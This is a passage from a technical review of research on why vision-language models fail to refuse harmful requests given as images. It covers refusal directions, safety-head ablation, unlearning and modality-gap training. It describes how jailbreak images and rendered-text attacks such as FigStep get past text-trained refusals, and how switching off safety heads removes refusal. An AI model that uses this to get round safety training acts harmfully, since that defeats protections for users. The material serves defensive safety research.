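In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question had a lower average score than a harmful question alone, though in InternVL3.5 the difference was small compared with the spread between individual requests. In four models, the video and harmless question together scored higher than the harmless question alone, so the footage seems to activate the direction somewhat, but less than harmful words do.

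The scores don't follow the refusals closely, however. In MiniCPM-V-4.5, adding a harmful video to a harmless question raised the score from 4.2 to 9.7, while refusals fell from 36% to 3%. Without a video, Qwen2-VL refused more harmless questions than harmful ones, yet the harmless ones scored lower. Many of these refusals may have been complaints about the missing video rather than reactions to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after researchers removed the safety-related direction, text models still refused about 30 to 50% of some requests that weren't safety problems. A single score may therefore miss some of the reasons a model refuses.

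Within the video answers, the direction did predict refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen refusal scored higher on it than a randomly chosen non-refusal 85 to 96% of the time. Chance is 50%, but the best 5% of random directions reached at least 75 to 83%, depending on the model, so much of this separation doesn't require a direction specific to refusal.

Their most direct evidence for the view comes from prompting the models to describe the visual evidence and take it into account before deciding whether to answer. With the same weights, videos and questions, the average unsafe rate fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The models evidently could use the footage to avoid harmful answers when the prompt told them to consider it. Qwen2.5-VL did so mostly by giving safe answers (63%) rather than refusing (37%).

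But an instruction can also make a model refuse more often whether or not a request is harmful. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models harmless questions with pictures that didn't show enough to answer them. Telling the models to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without giving a reason, raised refusal by 18 to 41 percentage points. The tests of the video prompt used only harmful footage, so they don't show how often the prompt would make a model refuse harmless footage. Having a model describe the harm also puts it into words, which should help if the original problem was poor translation.

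### Understanding that comes after the safety check

A model might also fail to refuse because it recognises the harm too late. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that the parts of a model that control refusal are mostly in earlier layers than the parts that interpret a picture and its question together. They studied MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters.

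They first looked for the attention heads that matter for safety. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For 100 harmful requests that a model refused, they switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how far this turned the main direction of the final layer's activity. They left out heads that ranked equally high for ordinary questions. The remaining heads were mostly in the earlier layers. Switching off the top five raised the rate of unsafe responses to previously refused requests by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2.

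This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to refusal, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of the refusal phrases on their list, so nonsense from a damaged model would also have counted as unsafe.

The researchers plotted the last token's hidden states layer by layer to locate understanding. Harmful and harmless requests were mixed in the early layers, separated clearly around layer 15 of MiniGPT-v2, and mixed again later. The separation could partly reflect the format of the requests, because the two kinds came from different datasets and some of the harmful pictures contained only a typed list. The researchers also found with the logit lens that readable words became steadily more common after layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. They took these as the layers where understanding is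 well developed.

Their method, SASA, feeds this later understanding back to an earlier layer. If $h_s$ is a token's hidden state at the earlier "safety" layer and $h_f$ is its state at the later layer, SASA replaces $h_s$ with

$$h'_s = \frac{h_s \cdot h_f}{h_f \cdot h_f}\, h_f$$

For example, if $h_s = (2, 4)$ and $h_f = (1, 1)$, the inner products are $h_s \cdot h_f = 6$ and $h_f \cdot h_f = 2$, so the new state is $(6/2) \times (1, 1) = (3, 3)$. The new state lies along the later state, and the earlier state affects only its length and sign. The researchers projected layer 15 back to layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and layer 18 back to layer 17 in Qwen-VL.

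SASA's second part decides whether to refuse. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's scores for the first word of its answer. If the probe labels a request harmful, the system refuses. They trained it on 330 examples, and unsafe rates dropped sharply.

| Unsafe rate before and after SASA (%) | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | FigStep (harmful rendered text) |
|---|---|---|---|
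| MiniGPT-v2 | 98.9 → 1.3 | 93.4 → 9.9 | 99.4 → 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.9 → 0.6 | 93.4 → 5.3 | 95.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 91.5 → 0.1 | 61.9 → 5.8 | 94.0 → 0.0 |

The probe issues these refusals, so the table doesn't show that feeding understanding back restored the model's own refusal. In LLaVA-1.5, a probe without the projection already classified 97.5% of the MM-SafetyBench requests and 95% of the FigStep requests correctly. The projection helped most on VLGuard, where it raised accuracy from 59.2% to 94.4%. This benefit may not depend on correcting the order of the layers. Projecting LLaVA-1.5's layer 15 forwards to layer 17 still gave an overall accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.5% for projecting it back to layer 13.

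The probe's success supports the view better than the account of timing does. In a harder test, Wang, Ma and colleagues paired MM-SafetyBench requests with harmless ones in the same format and trained the probe on only ten examples. Without the projection, it still classified 97.0% correctly in LLaVA-1.5. Information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones therefore reaches the end of the model, even though the model answers nearly all the harmful ones.

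### Making refusal respond to the picture

If refusal responds mostly to words, training could connect it to pictures directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, include such a correction in CR-VLM, a method that lets an operator choose which subjects a model should refuse. They argue that changing hidden states at late text positions can let text outweigh the picture, so that vision "contributes only weakly" to refusal. They give this as a reason for their design but don't measure it on harmful pictures.

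To obtain a refusal direction, they add a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to each forbidden request, average the hidden states, and subtract the average without the added words. This gives a usable direction even if the model wouldn't have refused by itself. A small added network then learns to move forbidden requests along the direction and to leave permitted ones almost unchanged. The part of its loss that deals with vision is

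$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i r'_i,\ \sum_i r_i\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is the change in hidden states between a permitted picture and a forbidden picture followed by the refusal, with no question in either case. The term $r'_i$ is the corresponding change that the network produces when questions are present. The loss rewards the network for making the two changes point the same way. But $r_i$ also includes the effect of adding "Sorry," so it isn't purely visual.

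Without this loss, LLaVA-1.5-7B was less likely to begin with a refusal when given pictures with blank text. When questions were present, the loss raised the cosine similarity to a vision-only reference by only 0.01 to 0.06 across six subjects. With the complete method, the model refused 93 to 99.5% of forbidden questions and at most 9.5% of permitted ones.

These were school and university questions on subjects such as biology and geography, and their wording often reveals the subject. The results show that training can make a model refuse a chosen category of questions, but they provide little evidence about harm that appears only in a picture. They also make it less clear that words reliably trigger refusal, because the four models refused at most 2.5% of the forbidden science questions when given a written instruction to refuse the forbidden subjects.

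### Detecting harm and causing refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones is not necessarily the one that makes a model refuse. In three text models, they computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the fixed text that follows it. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

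Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests could make the models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show how the two differed. The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, and that the refusal direction mostly made a negative reply more likely.

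This makes the view more plausible, because it shows that a model can represent harm and still not refuse. For many harmful requests that the text models answered, their representations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for harmful requests they refused. This sign of recognition barely changed after further training made the models answer harmful requests. Visual training could weaken refusal in the same way without removing recognition. If so, the separation between recognition and refusal isn't specific to pictures, though it remains unclear why pictures produce it so often.

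The same result weakens the evidence from refusal scores. Hidden states at the end of the input may be similar because the model is about to answer in both cases. A low score for a harmful video could then reflect only that the model didn't refuse. The score also can't distinguish this view from poor translation. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first records harm and the second drives refusal, and the model refuses when the second exceeds 3.

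| Request | Hidden state | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Harmful text | (4, 4) | 5.7 | Refuses |
| Harmful picture, fully recognised | (4, 0) | 2.8 | Answers |
| Harmful picture, poorly translated | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Answers |

The difference between the two text states is $(4, 4)$, which becomes about $(0.71, 0.71)$ when scaled to length 1. Both pictures score $4 \times 0.71 = 2.8$, although the model recognises all the harm in one and only half of it in the other.

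Methods that detect danger from hidden states have the same limitation. *HiddenDetect* (2025) compares hidden states with a vector built from refusal words, and can flag an unsafe request before the model answers. A successful detector shows that useful information is present, but the model's refusal may not depend on it. Wang, Ma and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by switching off safety heads, a method that *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (2025) also describes. If the model then stops refusing requests that it used to refuse, the heads mattered for those requests, but the test doesn't explain why other harmful pictures failed to activate them.

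Testing this view would require an intervention that changes recognition and refusal separately. Researchers could first check that harmful pictures and their captions reach similar levels along a harmfulness direction when paired with the same question. They could then increase harmfulness at the picture's positions. If the model began to refuse, the picture's original signal was probably too weak, which would fit the translation view. If the model judged the picture more harmful but kept answering, while the same change to a caption caused refusal, the connection from visual harm to refusal would be missing. Adding the refusal direction wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because it can produce refusal whatever the model recognises. The gains from TGA don't distinguish between them either, because TGA changed how the model represented pictures throughout the network.

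Such an experiment also needs controls. Suresh and colleagues supply a model for them in their work on unanswerable questions, where they shifted hidden states along a direction $v$ by a fixed amount $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

They planned to repeat the shift along a random direction and along one computed after shuffling the "answered" and "refused" labels. They also found no sign that the models began refusing ordinary requests to describe pictures. They note that even a successful shift proves only that a direction can influence refusal. To show that the unaltered model relies on that direction, researchers would also have to remove the direction's natural contribution and find that the model stops refusing harmful pictures but still recognises the harm.

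## The view that safety training on text carries over to pictures

The explanations so far start from cases in which refusal learned on text fails on pictures. Some researchers argue that developers can prevent such failures with safety training on text alone. They reason that the same backbone generates the text of every answer, one token at a time, whatever form the request takes, so training that changes what it generates should work for every kind of input.

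This argument is stronger than it may look because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. When the model chooses the 60th token of a harmful answer, the sequence contains the request and the 59 tokens that the model has already written. Those 59 are the same whether the user typed the request or showed it in a photograph. A backbone that has learned not to continue such text could therefore stop in both cases, even if it had failed to recognise the harm in the picture, though it might write a few harmful words first.

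### Unlearning harmful answers

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, gave this view its first clear statement and test. (The published version has a more cautious title, *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*) They used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. Their loss has three parts:

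$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) + \ell(x_h, y_r) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x_n)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell(x, y) = -\log P(y \mid x)$ is the usual loss for an answer $y$ to a request $x$. The first part makes a harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful request $x_h$ less likely, because its minus sign reverses ordinary training. The second part makes a refusal $y_r$ to the same request more likely. The third part is the KL divergence between the model and its original version $P_0$ on harmless requests $x_n$. It is zero when the two versions give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

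For example, suppose the harmful answer starts with a probability of 0.2 and the refusal with 0.05. The loss is −0.5 × 1.61 + 3.00, or about 2.19. If training lowers the first probability to 0.01 and raises the second to 0.6, with a divergence of 0.02 on harmless requests, the loss drops to −0.5 × 4.61 + 0.51 + 0.02, or about −1.77. The first term falls without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero. It also doesn't depend on what the model writes instead, so a model can lower it by writing nonsense.

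Chakraborty and colleagues applied this loss to LLaVA-1.5 and the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6. They trained only small matrices added to the backbone and left the encoder and projector unchanged. The harmful text came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions with answers, and the harmless text from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

For comparison, they also trained on pictures with text. They used FigStep for both unlearning and ordinary refusal training, and the more varied JailBreakV-28K only for refusal training. They evaluated the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

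| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe rate, text requests (%) | Unsafe rate, Jailbreak in Pieces (%) | Unsafe rate, JailBreakV subset (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep pictures | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Refusal training, FigStep pictures | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training, JailBreakV pictures | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

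Text unlearning brought every unsafe rate below 8%, and LLaVA-1.6's rates on the two picture tests fell to 2.1% and 1.6%. Three volunteers who didn't know which model had written which answer found a similar drop in LLaVA-1.5, from 92% to 7.7% on Jailbreak in Pieces. That test is the most relevant here because it pairs altered pictures with bland text. In one example, the unlearned model named the drug equipment in a picture and then declined to help. So after safety training on text alone, the backbone could refuse because of something that appeared only in a picture.

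The researchers conclude that picture data offer no benefit and take about six times as long to train on. The difference in training time is clear, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures. The FigStep examples all use one kind of rendered text, while the text data cover many kinds of harm. FigStep also doesn't include answers, so the researchers used LLaVA-1.5's own answers as the harmful ones to unlearn. The volunteers judged only 54% of the model's FigStep answers harmful, so the training may have pushed the model away from many harmless answers.

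With the more varied JailBreakV pictures, even ordinary refusal training reached 7.9% on Jailbreak in Pieces, almost the same as text unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues say that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes pictures. Benchmark leakage can also make text-only training look sufficient. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found existing tests in which the wording of the question gives away the harm in the picture.

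Unlearning left accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, at about 68%, so the model hadn't begun to refuse whenever it saw a picture. Its answers to TruthfulQA got worse by one measure, as their average score from a model of human preferences fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Neither set contains harmless requests that look harmful, so whether unlearning causes over-refusal remains unknown.

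### From text to pictures and back

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the text experiment and added the reverse, unlearning with pictures and testing on text. They used three models with different connectors: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP with its Q-Former, and IDEFICS, which uses gated cross-attention as Flamingo does. They kept the same loss and the same loss weights as before, and again trained only the backbone.

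They report two measures. One is the share of answers that Llama Guard 4 classifies as unsafe. The other counts every answer that contains none of 28 refusal phrases such as "I cannot", whether or not the answer is harmful.

| Before → after unlearning (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on text, tested on FigStep: unsafe | 33.8 → 0.4 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Trained on text, tested on FigStep: no refusal phrase | 85.6 → 0.9 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 92.6 → 0.0 |
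| Trained on pictures, tested on text: unsafe | 36.1 → 13.9 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 31.9 → 9.7 |
| Trained on pictures, tested on text: no refusal phrase | 73.6 → 40.3 | 95.2 → 3.1 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that text unlearning carries over to pictures better than picture unlearning carries over to text. Their main comparison is between 0.4% and 13.9%, both for LLaVA-1.5. The 0.4% is for FigStep, so the "harmful pictures" are pictures of words. The result confirms that the training applies to words a model reads visually, but it doesn't cover photographs of weapons or drugs. Jailbreak in Pieces is better evidence for those.

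The second figure comes from ten answers to 72 typed requests. The researchers wrote six requests for each of 12 harmful subjects, varying in how direct they are. Some are close to legitimate questions, such as one about the materials for controlled demolition in mining. FigStep's 500 pictures all have a similar style, so part of the difference between the two directions may reflect an easier test.

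Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, made a closer comparison and found the opposite. They trained models to forget facts about 250 people, places, films and other subjects that the models could recognise by name and by sight. Each test question had two versions with the same answer, one naming the subject and one showing it. They trained the models on either names or pictures, using either gradient ascent (only the first of the three parts of the unlearning loss) or refusal training with answers such as "I don't know".

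| Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the facts (%) | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Gradient ascent, names | 55.1 | 74.2 |
| Gradient ascent, pictures | 66.8 | 52.4 |
| Refusal training, names | 52.9 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training, pictures | 64.3 | 48.8 |

Gradient ascent on names lowered the model's score by 30.0 points on named subjects but only 8.4 on pictured ones, so about 28% of the effect carried over to pictures. With gradient ascent on pictures, about 61% of the effect carried over to names. The 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern.

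The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Giving harmful answers is a broad behaviour, and training can discourage it where the backbone generates the answer. But a model can forget where a singer was born just by losing the connection between her name and the town, and her photograph may still lead to the town by another route. Qwen3-VL is also much newer than the three models Balaji and colleagues tested. At the least, neither direction has a general advantage.

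### The role of the connector

Balaji and colleagues think the connector determines how far unlearning carries over. InstructBLIP's Q-Former compresses each picture into 32 tokens, which they say ties the processing of pictures and text closely together. LLaVA's projector places visual tokens beside the words, so the backbone could learn to treat the two separately.

The experiment has only one model for each connector, and those models also differ in their encoders and training. For example, InstructBLIP's developers left its Vicuna backbone unchanged, while LLaVA's retrained theirs. IDEFICS is hard to rank because its results differ between two parts of the paper. After picture unlearning, its unsafe rate on typed requests is 9.7% in one part and 1.4% in the other, though the training is nominally the same. The share of answers without a refusal phrase is 31.9% in the first and 4.2% in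 the second. LLaVA-1.5 stayed well above InstructBLIP in both parts, so that difference is more reliable, though its cause is unclear.

The researchers also trained the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately on pictures. The models became safer on typed requests only when the backbone was trained, so the researchers infer that harmful behaviour is located in the language model. For LLaVA, however, the result follows from the design, because a typed request with no picture never passes through the encoder or the connector. Training either one can't change the answer, and the unsafe rate stayed at exactly 36.1%.

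### Two figures for rendered text

The strongest evidence against the view comes from a second set of pictures of text. Balaji and colleagues rendered the text in 11 styles, on subjects that the training had covered, and showed the pictures to the models that had unlearned from text. They report in one place that 58 to 69% of the suppressed behaviour came back, but elsewhere they give 19.2% for what appears to be the same failure.

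Both figures come from this set but measure different things. The range of 58 to 69% is the share of answers without a refusal phrase, which was 57.7% for InstructBLIP, 64.4% for IDEFICS and 69.2% for LLaVA-1.5. The 19.2% is InstructBLIP's unsafe rate as measured by Llama Guard. The same rate was 16.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 39.4% for IDEFICS.

Neither measure shows how much behaviour "came back", because the researchers don't report how the original models responded to these pictures. The higher range also includes confused answers, which may be common when an older model struggles to read a style. Llama Guard's figures, however, are probably too low, because three human annotators found that it missed 74% of the harmful answers given after unlearning. The paper also says the set has 90 pictures, but five of the six percentages are impossible with 90, while all six fit 104.

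Even so, only 0.9% of LLaVA-1.5's answers lacked a refusal phrase on FigStep, compared with 69.2% on the new set, although both show harmful requests as words. Text unlearning therefore doesn't carry over to rendered text in general, and success on one familiar style is a poor predictor of success on others.

### Unlearning in the most influential blocks

To make unlearning carry over better, Balaji and colleagues developed CrossInf, which trains only the blocks of the backbone that respond most to both kinds of input. A block, in their usage, is one kind of matrix in one layer, such as the one that computes attention queries in layer 15.

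CrossInf needs the usual harmful training examples in one form and a small set of harmful probe examples in the other. For every block $b$, it computes how large a change each example would make to that block's weights (the size of the gradient). With these sizes as the rows of $G_f$ for the $n_f$ training examples and $G_{\text{cross}}$ for the probes, the block's score is

$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\Big|\big(G_{\text{cross}}\, C^{-1} G_f^{\top}\big)_{ij}\Big|, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n_f}\,G_f^{\top} G_f + \lambda I$$

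where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the simplest case, there is one training example, one probe and one number for each. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a block has gradients of 2 for the training example and 3 for the probe. Then $C = 4 + 1 = 5$ and the score is 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2. A second block with gradients of 2 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so CrossInf would choose the first. It then applies the ordinary unlearning loss to the highest-scoring blocks and freezes the others. The probes affect only this choice, and the scoring added less than 9% to the training time.

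After picture unlearning, CrossInf reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate on typed requests from 13.9% to 1.4%, or from ten answers to one. The rate reached zero in the other two models. But the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. The paper's examples show why fewer unsafe answers did not mean more refusals. The model repeats the question or writes "I don't know" over and over instead of refusing, which the open-ended first part of the loss allows. Such an answer is safe, but it doesn't show the user that the model has recognised a harmful request.

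The reported improvement on the new rendered text depends on the share of blocks trained. The researchers say they chose 50% for LLaVA-1.5 and 30% for the other two models, but their main results for this test use whichever share performed best on it.

| Answers without a refusal phrase, rendered text (%) | All blocks trained | CrossInf, best share for this test | CrossInf, share chosen for the main experiments |
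|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 62.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7 | 13.5 | 63.5 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 | 3.8 | 22.1 |

With the shares chosen for the main experiments, LLaVA-1.5 improved little by this measure and InstructBLIP got worse. Llama Guard flagged no answers from any of the three models as harmful, but it misses most harmful answers after unlearning.

It is also unclear how much the influence scores contribute. The score measures how strongly a block responds to both sets of examples, not whether a change that makes one set safer would also make the other safer. Training the same number of randomly chosen blocks would show whether the choice of blocks matters or whether training fewer blocks is enough. For IDEFICS, the improvement on typed requests from 9.7% to zero is about as large as the difference between the two nominally identical runs without CrossInf.

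### Suppressed answers and remaining knowledge

Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes what the models tend to write without erasing the underlying knowledge. The failures on rendered text directly support this conclusion, because a model that gives a harmful answer to one style of picture must still be able to produce that answer.

They also measured changes inside the models with centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, where 1 means no change. In LLaVA-1.5, text unlearning reduced the share of FigStep answers without a refusal phrase from 86% to 1%, but the similarity for harmful pictures stayed at 0.95. The weights had changed most in the last quarter of the layers. Both findings fit a model that still represents the harmful content but has learned to answer differently in its last layers. They don't prove it, because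 an overall similarity of 0.95 is compatible with a small but decisive change along a single direction, such as a refusal direction.

The facts experiment had a similar result. After gradient ascent on names, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by 30.0 points on direct questions but by only 12.9 points, from 69.7% to 56.8%, on questions that required linking two facts. The model could still use much of the knowledge when asked indirectly.

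Ordinary refusal training also suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, so suppression isn't a failure in itself. But it means that safety training on text protects against harmful pictures only where the learned change in answering also applies. In LLaVA-1.5, that change can apply to bland requests with harmful pictures but not to text rendered in unfamiliar styles.

### Why ordinary refusal training may carry over less

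Refusal training makes a refusal more likely as the whole answer, so it mainly affects how an answer begins. If a picture leads the model to begin with a helpful phrase, that training does little to make it stop later. Unlearning lowers the probability of every token in the harmful answer, including those in the middle, where the preceding part of the answer is the same for typed and pictured requests. In examples from Chakraborty and colleagues, a model with refusal training continued a harmful answer once it had begun, while the unlearned model began to describe the picture and then declined.

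They also suggest that training a model to give one fixed refusal encourages it to memorise the training requests, whereas pushing it away from harmful answers leaves it freer to generalise. In their fairest comparison, on FigStep, both methods trained on the same pictures, and the unsafe rate on Jailbreak in Pieces was 28.5% after unlearning and 61.1% after refusal training. But they report no results for refusal training on text alone, which usually fails on pictures. Their unlearning loss also contains a refusal term, and they didn't test the loss's three parts separately.

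The order of training also differs. Adapted models usually get ordinary refusal training before visual training, which can weaken the refusals. Both unlearning studies trained the finished vision-language model, so no later visual training could undo the effect. This may be why they found a lot of transfer, while Xu and colleagues, who gave a backbone extra safety training on text before adapting it, found little. It may also explain part of the conflict with *MSR-Align* (2025), which reports that text-only safety methods generalise poorly to vision-language models.

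Liu, Chen and colleagues compared refusal training with gradient ascent on the same text, after visual training was complete. About 31% of the effect of refusal training on names carried over to pictures, slightly more than the 28% for gradient ascent. The training covered facts rather than harmful requests, but the result does not support the idea that pushing a model away from an answer generalises better than teaching it to decline.

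## Whether narrowing the distance between image and text restores refusal

If refusal fails because an image moves hidden states away from those that text produces, reducing that distance should restore refusal. CMRM and ShiftDC corrected the hidden states of models that were already trained, with partial success. Yang and colleagues' method, ReGap, instead reduces the distance during training. Its training data contain no refusals or safety examples, so it tests this explanation more cleanly than extra safety training would. If the model refuses more afterwards, it is probably using what the backbone had already learned from text.

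### A distance summed over layers

Yang and colleagues measure the gap with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR). Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, designed it to judge the caption stage of training without having to run the second stage. MIR treats the visual tokens and the text tokens at each layer as two clouds of points and measures how far apart the clouds are:

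1. Run about 100 pictures and texts through the model and collect the hidden states $f_k^v$ of the visual tokens and $f_k^t$ of the text tokens at every layer $k$.
2. Multiply both by the factor $\alpha_k$ that gives the text tokens an average length of 1. This makes layers comparable but keeps any difference in length between visual tokens and text.
3. Discard tokens of unusual length, a step written as $\omega$.
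4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two clouds at each layer, add up the layers and take the logarithm.

In symbols,

$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_k \Big[\lVert \mu_{v,k} - \mu_{t,k}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{v,k} + \Sigma_{t,k} - 2(\Sigma_{v,k}\Sigma_{t,k})^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a cloud after steps 2 and 3, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which describes its spread. In one dimension, the second part is just the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the text tokens have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the visual tokens have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Moving the visual tokens' mean to 1 lowers it to 2.

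MIR hardly changed when Huang and colleagues replaced photographs of people with landscapes or scanned documents, or when they paired pictures with unrelated news text instead of captions. It therefore measures how differently a model represents images and text, not whether the model captures the meaning of a particular picture. That suits the displacement view, but MIR would be a poor measure for the failed-translation view, because a model could have a low MIR and still fail to represent what is dangerous in a photograph.

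### Correlations from six checkpoints

Yang and colleagues compared the gap with safety using the 750 harmful prompts and matching web pictures from HADES, a benchmark introduced in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024). After fine-tuning, MIR and the unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 across the models. MIR after the caption stage correlated with both the final unsafe rate (0.78) and MIR after fine-tuning (0.93), so the gap seems to arise early and persist.

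These correlations are based on very few models. The paper's appendix lists six checkpoints, including ReGap's own. Some share a projector, so the six have only four distinct MIR values after the caption stage. Even with six independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither correlation with the unsafe rate does.

The models also differ in size and training data. Huang and colleagues found that models with a lower MIR generally scored better on ordinary picture tests, so a low MIR may partly reflect good training overall.

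The trend has exceptions, so a small gap is evidently not enough to make a model safe. ReGap's version of LLaVA-1.5 has a lower MIR after fine-tuning than ShareGPT4V (1.85 against 2.53) but a higher unsafe rate on the web pictures (52.0% against 47.2%).

### What the penalty rewards

MIR is too slow and numerically unstable to use as a training loss, so ReGap adds a simpler penalty to the caption loss. For $m$ visual tokens $f_a^v$ and $n$ text tokens $f_b^t$ from the same picture and caption, it is the average squared distance over all pairs:

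$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert f_a^v - f_b^t\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is the usual caption loss. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ early in training so that the two parts have about the same size, then keep it fixed. The penalty applies to the vectors that enter the backbone's first layer. It makes training take about 5% longer.

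Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as fine-grained matching between pictures and text, but it doesn't match patches with words. If $\bar t$ is the average of the caption's word vectors, we can rewrite the penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\lVert f_a^v - \bar t\,\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\lVert f_b^t - \bar t\,\rVert^2$$

The second sum doesn't depend on the projector, so the penalty pulls every visual token towards the same point, the average word vector of the caption. Suppose a caption has two words with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the picture has two visual tokens. If each visual token lands exactly on a different word, the four squared distances are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and the penalty is 1. If both land on the average, (0.5, 0.5), the penalty is 0.5, so two identical tokens score better than a perfect word-for-word match.

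Only the caption loss keeps the visual tokens from all becoming the same. ReGap is therefore a fair test of whether moving images closer to text restores refusal, but a weak test of whether translating each part of an image better would. ReGap reduced the distance substantially from its starting point in LLaVA-1.5, where image–text distances were more than 30 times the distances between text vectors.

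### How much of the lost safety came back

A drop in the unsafe rate is easier to interpret as a share of the safety that the picture took away. With $U$ for the unsafe rate, the recovered share is

$$R = \frac{U_{\text{undefended}} - U_{\text{ReGap}}}{U_{\text{undefended}} - U_{\text{text only}}}$$

On HADES with web pictures, the unsafe rate is 26.1% for text only, 68.3% for the undefended model and 52.0% with ReGap. The picture therefore costs 42.2 points of safety, and ReGap restores 16.3 of them, or 39%. The table gives the same calculation for every test of LLaVA-1.5-7B. (The version used here is LoRA, which was fine-tuned through small added matrices rather than all the backbone's weights.)

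| Test | Where the harm is | Text only (%) | Undefended (%) | With ReGap (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web pictures | Words | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 39 |
| HADES, pictures altered to provoke harmful answers | Words | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 34 |
| HADES, generated pictures | Words, in the paper's example | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 12 |
| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | Picture | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 16 |
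| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | Picture | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 6 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | Picture | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 0 |
| FigStep | Picture | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | Under 1 |

ReGap restores the most refusals when the typed prompt explicitly mentions the harm. The web pictures are a clear example, because Li and colleagues built every instruction around a harmful keyword and then searched for a picture of it. ReGap restores almost no refusals on FigStep, where the request is rendered as text in the image and the typed prompt is bland.

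This pattern suggests that displacement explains part of the failure to refuse harmful text, but that it probably isn't the main explanation when the harm is in the image. The failed-translation view or the view that refusal depends on words fits those cases better, though ReGap can't distinguish between the two.

The result on HADES with generated pictures doesn't clearly fit the pattern. Yang and colleagues write that its prompts "stay benign", but the example in their appendix is an explicit question about how to abandon a pet. If the other prompts are similar, the harm in this test is in the text, and ReGap recovered only 12% on it.

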